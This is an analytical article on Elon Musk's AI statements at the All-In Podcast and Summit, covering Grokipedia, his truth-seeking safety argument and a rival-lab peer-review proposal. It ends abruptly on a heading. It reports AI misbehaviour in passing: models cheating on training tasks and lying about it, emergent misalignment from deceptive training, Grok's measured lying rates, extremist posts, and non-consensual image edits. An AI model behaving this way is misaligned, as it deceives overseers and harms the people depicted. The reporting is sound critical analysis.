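# Elon Musk on AI at the All-In Podcast and Summit

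## The podcast, its hosts and Musk's 2024 odds on AI

The All-In Podcast is an American talk show about business, technology and politics. Four investors, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, have hosted it since March 2020. Since 2022 they have also run a yearly conference, the All-In Summit, and released its stage interviews as episodes. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has been a guest several times. He has used the show to estimate the odds that AI will wipe out humanity and to explain how he would prevent it. By then he was building the kind of system he was warning about, and his interviewers were his friends. One of them later led AI policy at the White House for more than a year.

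### The hosts and their ties to Musk

All-In advertises "insider takes on business, technology, and society", and "insider" fairly describes its four hosts. Calacanis, who moderates, built a network of blogs, sold it to AOL and became an early-stage investor. Palihapitiya was an executive at Facebook before he founded the investment firm Social Capital. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, sold his workplace software company Yammer to Microsoft for $1.2 billion, and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, a farm data business that Monsanto bought for $1.1 billion in 2013, and then The Production Board, a holding company for food and agriculture ventures.

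Sacks has the oldest connection to Musk. In 1999 he joined a startup that merged with Musk's X.com the following year to become PayPal. Sacks later invested in SpaceX, and Craft Ventures joined a 2021 funding round for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Palihapitiya pitched Tesla's convertible bonds to an investment conference in 2017. When Musk moved to buy Twitter in the spring of 2022, Calacanis offered his help in a text message, "you have my sword", that later came out in court. After the purchase closed that October, Calacanis and Sacks spent the first weeks inside the company helping Musk run it.

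Donald Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, and Sacks held the post until March 26, 2026. Bose reported for Reuters that he had served as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work in any twelve months. The cap counts days worked, so he could hold the job for more than a year. He moved to the president's council of science advisers as co-chair. Trump had appointed that council's first members a day earlier, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

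Sacks remained influential after leaving the post. In September, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. Basu's main evidence is that Trump weakened a plan for the government to review frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, after Sacks and industry leaders objected. The plan called for a 90-day review before release, which they said was far too long. Friedberg sits on the same science council, and Palihapitiya was mentioned in September as a candidate for a new AI czar job. Calacanis, by contrast, often criticizes Trump on Iran and inflation.

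On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) gave Clayton the title Sacks used to hold. Sacks now has an advisory seat and no executive post. The press still calls him a Trump adviser on AI, as CBS News did in September in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* and Hashim (2026) did in November in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*. Hashim found that two of the three directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation were senior executives at Craft Ventures.

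### Musk's appearances, 2022 to 2026

The table lists Musk's main appearances. The running order for the 2022 interview had no item on AI, and news coverage in 2023 focused on his comments about Ukraine and Taiwan. AI was a main topic in each appearance from 2024 on.

| Date | Occasion | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Summit, Miami Beach (by video) | Twitter's bots, Tesla, SpaceX, California, immigration |
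| September 2023 | Summit, Los Angeles | Starlink in Ukraine, Taiwan |
| September 9, 2024 | Summit, Los Angeles | **AI and robots**, government spending, free speech, Mars |
| September 2025 | Summit, Los Angeles (by video) | **AI and robots**, Starlink phones, his months in Washington |
| October 2025 | Podcast episode | **AI**, including xAI's encyclopedia Grokipedia and his lawsuit against OpenAI |
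| September 2026 | Summit | **AI**, including the proposal that rival companies test each other's models |

In 2025 Musk spoke from Tesla's engineering headquarters in Palo Alto and said he had not been to Washington since May, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025).

### What Musk had said and done before September 2024

By then, Musk had been warning about AI for a decade. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, traced the warnings to a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he made the remark about the demon. In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and sat on the original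 board of OpenAI until 2018.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada that month, and he announced it publicly in July, with the stated aim of understanding "the true nature of the universe". Critics inferred that he wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up. The dates are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with Musk fearing the race, not expecting it to stop and preferring to take part. Pastis noted that xAI took on Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser and recruited from DeepMind and Microsoft.

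His support for a California bill, SB 1047, is better evidence, because the bill could have hurt his own business. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have applied to a company with xAI's ambitions as well as to its rivals. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if they neglected these duties and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI and much of the venture capital industry opposed the bill. On August 26, 2024, Musk posted on X, formerly Twitter, that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, since he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years. The legislature passed it within days, and it was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision when Musk joined the hosts on stage. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

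### The September 2024 interview

Musk Wiki's *All-In Summit 2024*, an unofficial guide to his interviews, warns that the standard transcript of this conversation has no speaker labels and sometimes runs a host's words into Musk's, which makes it easy to misattribute quotes. The transcript also garbles the word "annihilation" at the critical moment and drops a verb from Musk's prediction about prices. A second transcription, on the site TubeGraph, includes the verb and has Musk saying that the cost of goods and services "will trend to zero".

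AI took up only part of the hour. Musk spent much of it on government, complaining that rules pile up every year because nobody removes the old ones, and that America was tied down like Gulliver by a million little strings. Two weeks earlier he had endorsed SB 1047, one of the most demanding AI bills in the country. The two positions are compatible if AI is a special case, and his post about the bill put AI among the products dangerous enough to regulate.

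Musk said AI was improving faster than any technology he had ever seen, "by far". He gave a probability of about 80 percent to a good outcome, an "age of abundance" in which nobody lacks goods or services, and the other 20 percent to annihilation. Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024) noted that he joked about it.

Musk bases his case for abundance on a formula in which an economy's output is average productivity per person multiplied by the number of people. If a robot can do a person's work, the number of workers no longer depends on births, and output can grow for as long as factories can make robots. This is why he said there is "no actual limit" to the economy. His reasoning about total output is sound, provided that energy, land and raw materials keep up. But it doesn't address who owns the robots, and whether "everyone can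 have everything they want" depends on that at least as much as on total output.

Musk expected Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing, to cost about $20,000 and to look after children, walk dogs and do the landscaping. He reasoned that anything made in sufficient volume ends up costing little more than its materials, and he put labor and materials for Optimus at not much over $10,000 once production reached a million a year. That is still well above zero, so prices would trend to zero, as claimed, only if robots also made the materials nearly free. He thought Tesla would take five or six years to reach a million a year, and he foresaw at least two humanoid robots per person, perhaps three. Business Insider reported a 30-year timeline for robots to "vastly exceed" people in number. Two robots for each of eight billion people makes 16 billion, and building them in 30 years would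 take more than 500 million a year on average, roughly six times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes. Musk conceded that he tends to be too optimistic about dates.

Musk gave no comparable argument for putting the odds at 80 percent for a good result and 20 percent for a fatal one. The pace of improvement is a reason to expect large effects soon, but it is not a basis for those odds. When the conversation turned to the 20 percent, he said "the most likely issue" was how to find meaning in a world where AI does everything a bit better than we do, and added that he knew more and more retired people who seemed to enjoy being retired. He did not describe any sequence of events by which people would die.

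Business Insider took this to mean a 20 percent chance of a "crisis of meaning", a few paragraphs after reporting a 20 percent risk of "human annihilation". It cannot mean both, because people need to be alive and provided for to wonder what they are for. The crisis of meaning therefore belongs in the prosperous 80 percent. On that reading, Musk moved from the outcome in which everyone dies to a drawback of the one in which everyone is rich. He therefore gave odds of annihilation in the interview but said almost nothing about how it would happen.

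### The same estimate in other places

A person's estimate of the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity is often called p(doom). Musk gave one in March 2024 at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference held six months before the All-In Summit. He said there was "some chance that it will end humanity" and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton on 10 or 20 percent "or something like that". Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* noted that Musk did not explain how he reached his figure. He proposed a remedy, an AI that seeks the truth as hard as it can, which became his main theme in 2025.

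In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he again gave odds of 10 to 20 percent, this time that AI "goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reported the remark alongside xAI's reported talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was only 20 percent. He gave no figure when he presented xAI's model Grok 4 that July. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted AI would most likely be good for humanity, and added that if it was not, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

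| Date | Place | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10 or 20 percent | AI "will end humanity" |
| September 2024 | All-In Summit | 20 percent | Annihilation |
| October 2024 | Riyadh | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20 percent | Annihilation |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 presentation | None | AI turns out bad for humanity |

These estimates do not quite express the same opinion, because they describe different events. AI could go bad in many ways that leave people alive, for instance by entrenching a dictatorship or putting machines permanently in charge, so the chance that it goes bad must be at least as large as the chance that it annihilates humanity. If the chance of annihilation is 20 percent, as Musk said in September, then the chance that AI "goes bad" cannot be 10 percent in October, and it can be 20 percent only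 if nearly every bad outcome kills everyone. Either he changed his mind within two months or, much more likely, he was not distinguishing between the two events. His September figures of 80 percent for abundance and 20 percent for annihilation also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future that, like most of history, is neither.

None of the figures has a time frame either. If the danger were the same every year, a total risk of 20 percent would mean about 4.4 percent a year over five years, about 0.7 percent over 30 years, the horizon Musk gave for his robots, and about 0.2 percent over a century. Someone who believed the annual risk was 4.4 percent would have grounds to drop everything else, while someone who believed it was 0.2 percent might reasonably put AI on a list with other long-run dangers. Hinton did give a time frame in December 2024, when he told BBC radio that the chance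 of human extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent. Musk gave one for AI's abilities in Riyadh, where he said that AI would be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two. People can check that forecast once the time has passed, but they can't do the same for a risk of annihilation with no date.

It is also unclear what Musk assumed in his estimate. It might be the risk if the race continues as it is, the risk after accounting for laws like SB 1047, or the risk if xAI succeeds in building the truth-seeking AI he considers safer. These risks could differ a great deal, and comparing them would be more useful than a single estimate to anyone deciding what to do.

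If Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is sincere, he believes the danger is real but doesn't think disaster is the most likely result. Those odds are still serious, since few people would board an aircraft that had the same chance of crashing. But the estimate describes how worried Musk is, and he says he based the figure partly on Hinton's, so the two men's estimates are not fully independent.

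Press coverage tended to blur what differences there were. The Hans India's headline turned "end humanity" into a "threat to humanity", a weaker claim that hardly anybody would put as low as 10 percent. Musk Wiki treats the 80/20 split as the same outlook he gave in other interviews. Merging the figures this way turns a loose range ("10 or 20 or something like that") into a point estimate of 20. It is just as easy to read too much into the differences. A graph of the four figures by date would appear to show Musk's fear rising, falling and rising again between March 2024 and February 2025, but he never mentioned a reason for any of these changes.

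## Grok, Grokipedia and "maximally truth-seeking" AI in the 2025 interviews

In April 2023, well before he put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent in 2024, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". His theory, as Fortune (2023) summarized it, was that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. By 2025 truth-seeking had become the selling point of Grok, xAI's family of models and the chatbot built on them. Musk explained how he meant to make Grok truthful in the Summit interview published on September 10 and in an All-In episode from about October 31 that marked three years since he bought Twitter.

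### Rewriting what Grok learns from

Language models learn from text that contains mistakes. In The Singju Post's transcript of the Summit, Musk describes a plan to have Grok correct this text before the next Grok is trained on it. Grok takes a document, such as a Wikipedia page, book, PDF or website, and works out what in it is true, partly true, false or missing. It then rewrites the document to remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add the missing context. The plan is for xAI to repeat this across "the corpus of human knowledge".

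A host was the first to bring up publishing this, asking whether xAI could release the result as a "Grokipedia". In the transcript, Musk then complains that Wikipedia is biased, and a host promises to talk to the team about it. Only Musk had a team to talk to, so the speaker labels are probably swapped and a host probably made the complaint.

Grokipedia went online on October 27, seven weeks later, and in that week's episode Musk described how xAI had made it. Speak AI's *Elon Musk*, a machine transcript, identifies speakers only by number and turns version 0.1 of the encyclopedia into "version 7.1", but it is clear enough which speaker is Musk. He said xAI had first trained Grok to think critically by breaking an argument into its axioms, checking that these were likely to be true and did not contradict one another, and checking that the conclusion probably followed. xAI then told Grok to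 go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete", researching the rest of the public internet as it went. Musk expected version 1.0 to be ten times better.

### Where errors get in

Whether a rewrite like this improves a text depends on how good the text was to begin with. Suppose a share *e* of the statements in it are false. Grok finds and fixes a share *d* of those, and spoils a share *f* of the true ones. Afterwards the share of false statements is

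*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a checker corrects 80 percent of false statements and makes 5 percent of true ones false (invented but plausible figures), it cuts the error rate of a website that was 10 percent wrong to 6.5 percent, but raises that of an encyclopedia that was 2 percent wrong to 5.3 percent. The more accurate the source, the fewer errors Grok can introduce before it makes the source worse, and Musk started with one of the more accurate sources on the internet.

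Grok will have trouble detecting some of the mistakes because it learned what sounds plausible from the uncorrected text. If an error appears across the whole web, Grok is likely to treat it as true. The critical-thinking test is of limited help, since false claims can be consistent with each other. Adding "missing context" is even riskier, because there is no original sentence to check an invented detail against.

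Training can then make an error permanent, because the next model learns the mistake from the rewritten page and is less likely to flag it when it checks that page. Grokipedia also has a shorter feedback loop. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found articles that cite conversations with the Grok chatbot as sources. Other companies' models could pick up the errors too, though for now they rarely consult Grokipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reported that the marketing firm Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

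All of this depends on *d* and *f*, which xAI could measure. In October, Musk was asked whether the field needed a benchmark for how far a body of text strays from the truth, and he said there were already a lot of tests. He said he had "complete confidence" in Grokipedia because Wikipedia was "not a very good product".

### What researchers found in Grokipedia

*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 matched pairs of articles, based on Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages, as they stood in November 2025. About a third of the Grokipedia articles were near copies of the Wikipedia versions. The rest were longer and harder to read. Across the whole sample, Grokipedia had 20 references per thousand words and Wikipedia had 35. The rewritten articles cited news sources that were further right on average than Wikipedia's, though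 still mostly left-leaning.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, in *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), found that academic work and journalism made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. They repeated the comparison in September 2026 on 200 articles about core topics, and the academic share was lower on Grokipedia in 88 percent of the pairs.

Musk had called Grokipedia "neutral instead of biased". Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested something close to that claim by comparing Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's article read as though its writer was more conservative than Wikipedia's. This was true for only about half of Democrats. The pattern followed ideology more than party. Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians' biographies further right and the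 most liberal ones' further left, which isn't neutral in any ordinary sense. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no extra tilt, which counts against the suspicion that he uses the encyclopedia to help his allies.

These studies measure copying, sourcing and slant, but an article can do badly on all three without containing a false statement. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) addresses accuracy more directly. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read the articles about himself and found many errors, though he thought Grok was good at digging up obscure details. His account covers only his own biography and gives no error rate. To support Musk's claim that Grokipedia is "way more accurate", someone would have to check a random sample of statements from both encyclopedias without knowing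 which encyclopedia each statement came from.

Musk also called Wikipedia out of date. Grokipedia stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026, according to *grokipedia*, Masnick and Moody's collection of Techdirt blog posts. They quote a test by the legal site Lawfare, which found that even the page on SpaceX did not mention the company's June stock market listing. Readers had suggested adding it, but their requests were still "in review". Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that updates had resumed by late September.

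### Why truth is supposed to make AI safe

An accurate encyclopedia is useful, but it is a long way from there to the survival of humanity, and Musk did not make the connection in either 2025 conversation. At the Summit he recommended "a philosophy of curiosity" to people. In October he discussed safety mostly in terms of who controls Tesla: he wanted about 25 percent of the votes so that he could keep its robots from turning into a Terminator scenario, while shareholders could still fire him if he went insane. He gave the full argument in February 2026, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly as follows:

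1. An AI that has to assert what it does not believe, or hold contradictory axioms, can "go insane and do terrible things".
2. An AI trained to pursue the truth is under no such pressure.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it, including what becomes of humanity.
4. A growing human civilization is more interesting than a planet of rocks, and wiping it out would make room for only a few more robots.
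5. So a truth-seeking, curious AI will probably keep humanity around and want to see it flourish.

Musk's example for the first premise is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to the monolith without letting them know what it is, so it concludes that it must deliver them dead. Musk draws the moral that nobody should make an AI lie. He told the story again to his biographer Walter Isaacson in an October 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translated into Chinese.

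Some evidence supports the premise. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which suggests that teaching a model one kind of deceit can worsen its behavior more widely.

HAL is a poor example, however, because nothing in Musk's retelling requires it to believe anything false. HAL knows what the monolith is and what its orders are, and it correctly works out that killing the astronauts would satisfy both orders. The problem is that it has no objection to killing them. A stronger commitment to truth would not have changed its answer.

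Patel made the same point with another example. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were very successful at seeking the truth about physics, but that did not make it safe to give them power. Musk answered that scientists trapped in a bad system do physics within it. That may excuse them, but it also implies that being right about physics did not change their politics. Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the available atoms. Musk replied that identical robots would add little, whereas eliminating humanity would destroy irreplaceable information.

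That is a decent argument for keeping some humans, but it leaves open how many would be kept and how well they would live. Biologists are curious about mice, but laboratory mice do not flourish. Musk pointed out that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them, and in the Isaacson interview he said a superintelligence would probably treat people like chimpanzees in a reserve. Few people would call that a good outcome for humanity, and it is hard to reconcile with the "age of abundance" to which he gave an 80 percent chance in 2024.

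Musk gave his best reply when Patel asked about models that cheat on their training tasks and lie about it. "Reality is the best verifier", he said. He expected more and more training to consist of designing things and testing them, and a rocket with an error in it blows up whatever the AI claims. This is a good reason to expect capable AI to have accurate beliefs, and an AI with mistaken beliefs would be dangerous even if it meant well. But a test flight only shows whether the rocket works. As Patel said, an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. To address that, Musk proposed a different research program to build tools that trace a model's mistakes and deceptions to their origin inside the network, and he credited Anthropic with good work on it. He added that he was offering probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. He also thought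 it foolish to assume that humans could keep control of something vastly more intelligent. If he is right, an AI's values matter more than any means of shutting it off.

He later suggested a goal defined in terms of people, that an AI could maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, in an interview with *Tablet* magazine released on December 1, 2026, according to Huxiu's second *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). This goal answers the objection about HAL better than curiosity does, since killing people ends their freedom of action, but it has little to do with truth-seeking.

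### Who decides what is true

Musk told Patel that Grok should be "correct, not politically correct" and that its axioms should be as close to true as possible. Someone has to interpret that instruction. Nobody will dispute the boiling point of water, but disputes about immigration or the history of a war are mostly about which axioms to choose.

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on contested subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI changed Grok's instructions and explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it had searched for what the company or Musk might have said. The explanation is believable, and it would mean that nobody at xAI needed to tell Grok to defer to Musk.

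Musk has a better answer to this problem on X, where users can attach corrections called Community Notes to posts. A note appears only when people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is right. Musk told the hosts in October that the code and data are public, so anyone can recompute the result. On Grokipedia, readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them.

### Grok's safety record

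On July 8, 2025, two months before the Summit interview, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted the posts and apologized for "horrific behavior". It said a change to the code around the model had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. If both explanations are right, an instruction meant to make Grok more independent led it to repeat users' extremist views.

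xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. Musk argued that it was better than almost all graduate students in all disciplines at once, Fortune reported, but the company released no safety report with it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called this irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and in August it published a model card, a short document of test results.

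One of those results bears directly on Musk's first premise. The MASK test establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. By xAI's own figures, Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time, and Grok 4.1, released that November, lied 49 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering. xAI deserves credit for publishing these figures, but the newer model did worse, and both are far from maximally truth-seeking.

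Around the start of 2026, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs, most of them women and some of them children. Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations in January. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing and that it had no tolerance for child sexual exploitation. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. The main thing wrong with the altered photographs was that the people in them had not consented, though the images were also false in a sense. Grok did what its users asked, and a better grasp of the facts would not have stopped it.

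### Ten times the compute, twice the intelligence

At the Summit a host asked how much better a model gets with more computing power. Musk offered a rough rule of thumb, "for argument's sake": "10x more compute will double the intelligence". If *C* is compute and *I* is intelligence, then

*I*₂ / *I*₁ = 2^(log₁₀(*C*₂ / *C*₁)) ≈ (*C*₂ / *C*₁)^0.30

By Musk's rule, intelligence doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so a hundred times the compute gives four times the intelligence and a thousand times gives eight. The host had wondered whether doubling the compute would make a model 10 percent or 100 percent better, and by this rule it would be 23 percent better. Musk called the relationship logarithmic, but it is a power law, because each tenfold increase multiplies intelligence instead of adding a fixed amount. The returns still diminish steeply, since a billion times the compute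 would give 512 times the intelligence.

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what there would be 512 times as much of. Musk gave the example of going from an IQ of 100 to 200. But IQ scores rank people against each other, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 100. The average is 100 and a standard deviation is usually 15 points, so about one person in 75 billion would score 200.

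The same gap affects his forecasts. At the Summit he guessed that AI might be smarter than any single human at anything "as soon as next year", meaning 2026, and smarter than all humans together by about 2030. In February 2026 he told Patel that the second milestone was perhaps five or six years off, which moved it to 2031 or 2032. He also spoke of comparing silicon and biological intelligence by power, in petawatts. In the October episode he put the higher functions of a human brain at about 10 watts. At that rate, eight billion brains would use 80 gigawatts, and AI would overtake humanity once its chips drew more than that. But he also said that a gigawatt supercomputer still couldn't do everything one person can, so power doesn't measure intelligence either.

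The forecast for 2026 is easier to check, and it has less than four weeks to run. It looks good in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The forecast looks weaker for ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any model used to rewrite an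 encyclopedia.

So AI is not yet better than every human at everything. Musk said only that it "might" be, but two of his other forecasts were less hedged. In Riyadh in October 2024, he said AI would be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and that time has passed. He also told Patel he would be surprised if AI could not do everything a person at a computer can do by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's tasks were work of that kind.

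### The OpenAI lawsuit

Musk told the hosts in October that he had tried to slow AI down, and that it was coming whether he wanted it or not. He said he had started OpenAI because Google had nearly all the AI talent, computers and money, and its co-founder Larry Page did not take safety seriously. When Musk said they had to make sure AI didn't destroy humanity, Page called him a "speciesist". Calacanis said he had been there and heard it.

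Musk said he had come up with the idea for OpenAI, named it, provided its early funding and recruited its key people. He would probably own half of it if it had been an ordinary company. Instead he set it up as an open-source nonprofit, and he said its founding documents barred officers and founders from profiting. He was suing because OpenAI had turned itself into a closed business, and he thought it should still release its models for anyone to use. That remedy fits poorly with his fears about AI, since nobody can recall a model once the public has copies of it.

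OpenAI had already answered much of this in 2024, when it published some of Musk's old emails. It said he had agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, and had wanted majority ownership and the job of chief executive.

Musk expected a jury trial in February or March, but it took place later in the spring, and he lost in May 2026. KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) reported that OpenAI, whose chief executive had won, was planning to go public very soon.

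## The 2026 proposal that rival companies test each other's models

At the All-In Summit, held in Los Angeles from September 13 to 15, 2026, Musk proposed that all leading AI companies examine one another's models before release. He called this peer review. It would include his own company and OpenAI, against which he had lost a lawsuit four months earlier.

The hosts were interviewing Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to a forum user's summary of the recording, *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026), Musk joined by video about 27 minutes in and turned to peer review roughly two minutes later. Reports differ on the date. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, gives September 15, while IBTimes' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) puts his remarks on Monday, the 14th. Monday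 must be right, because The News International's *Elon Musk’s bold AI safety idea* (2026), which includes his remarks, came out at 2:17 a.m. Los Angeles time on the 15th. It was probably already Tuesday in Shanghai when he spoke.

### Amodei's essay and "Dario is right"

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) listed the essay's proposed steps: outside evaluators would work inside the leading labs with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually a global agreement would include China. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that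 the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops.

Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, counted him among three chief executives who wanted to slow down. 澎湃新闻 reported that Musk later said he agreed with Amodei about the danger but did not accept his whole plan for slowing and regulating AI. That fits what Musk had told *The Economist* in July, that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because he considered abundance the most likely outcome.

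President Trump rejected the essay on September 14, the day of Musk's talk, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. New legislation to slow AI therefore looked unlikely, but Musk's plan did not require any.

### The proposal in July and in September

Musk first set out the idea in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, published on July 23. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk wanted the testing to start "immediately" and considered even six months a long delay. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. He had endorsed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, so he had moved a long way toward self-regulation.

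| | *Economist* interview, July | All-In Summit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The leading AI companies | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies |
| Access | A week or two before release | Before release, through an API (a connection for sending a model questions) |
| What reviewers look for | Safety and security problems | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, deliberate deception |
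| If the developer ignores a fault | The government can step in | Rivals go public, and the developer risks enormous legal liability |
| Other cooperation | A call between the companies every few weeks | An agreement with China |

Musk told the hosts that every AI company has a "test harness", a set of tests that it runs on its models, and that the best thing for safety would be "everyone applying everyone else's test harness". He evidently meant that companies would run their tests on rivals' models, since he said developers would give rivals API access and that companies should stop "grading your own homework". His words could also describe each company running its rivals' tests on its own model, which would keep the model in-house but leave the company to report its own results.

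With eight or nine companies in the scheme, each new model would have seven or eight outside reviewers, which would mean a lot of work for the companies. If nine companies each released a major model every two months, each company would have to review 48 models a year. If each review took two weeks, a company would usually have about two in progress.

### One release, from access to launch

Suppose a company called Alder opens a model to its rivals on the 1st of the month and plans to release it on the 15th. On the 4th, a rival called Birch finds a way of phrasing questions that makes the model produce instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

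Birch can report the fault to Alder privately. It gains most from this if its own model doesn't have the same weakness and Alder takes a long time to fix it, because Birch faces less competition in the meantime. If Alder ignores the report, Birch can go public and may win some of Alder's customers. But if Alder fixes the problem in two days, Birch has done free testing for a competitor, and the only benefit is a safer world, which helps its other competitors just as much.

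Birch might therefore keep quiet. If the same trick works on Birch's own model, Alder would surely try it there next. Birch might also have a release coming up and hope that Alder will be lenient in return, or calculate that a scandal after Alder's launch would hurt Alder more than a repair beforehand. Alder might also be a major customer of Birch, as Anthropic is of SpaceX. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

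Now suppose that Birch finds only textbook biology and calls it a recipe for a weapon. If *G* is what Birch gains when nobody exposes the exaggeration, *L* is what it loses when somebody does, and *q* is the chance of exposure, then exaggerating pays on average when

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If Birch would lose three times as much from exposure as it stands to gain from exaggerating, exaggerating is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 25 percent. The gain is largest just before a big launch or share sale. The chance of exposure is lowest for the most serious accusations, because nobody can responsibly publish a virus recipe to show whether it works. Musk was right when he told *The Economist* that competitors have "an incentive to keep the others honest", but the scheme also needs a way to deter reviewers from exaggerating. An independent laboratory that repeated the disputed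 test in private would greatly raise the chance of exposure.

Musk also argued that more sets of tests catch more problems. If each of eight rivals has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a given fault, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will find it. If each rival reports only half of what it finds, the figure drops to 57 percent, which is still much better than 20 percent. The real gain would be smaller, since companies that all test for the same well-known dangers are likely to miss the same things.

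### Who rates films

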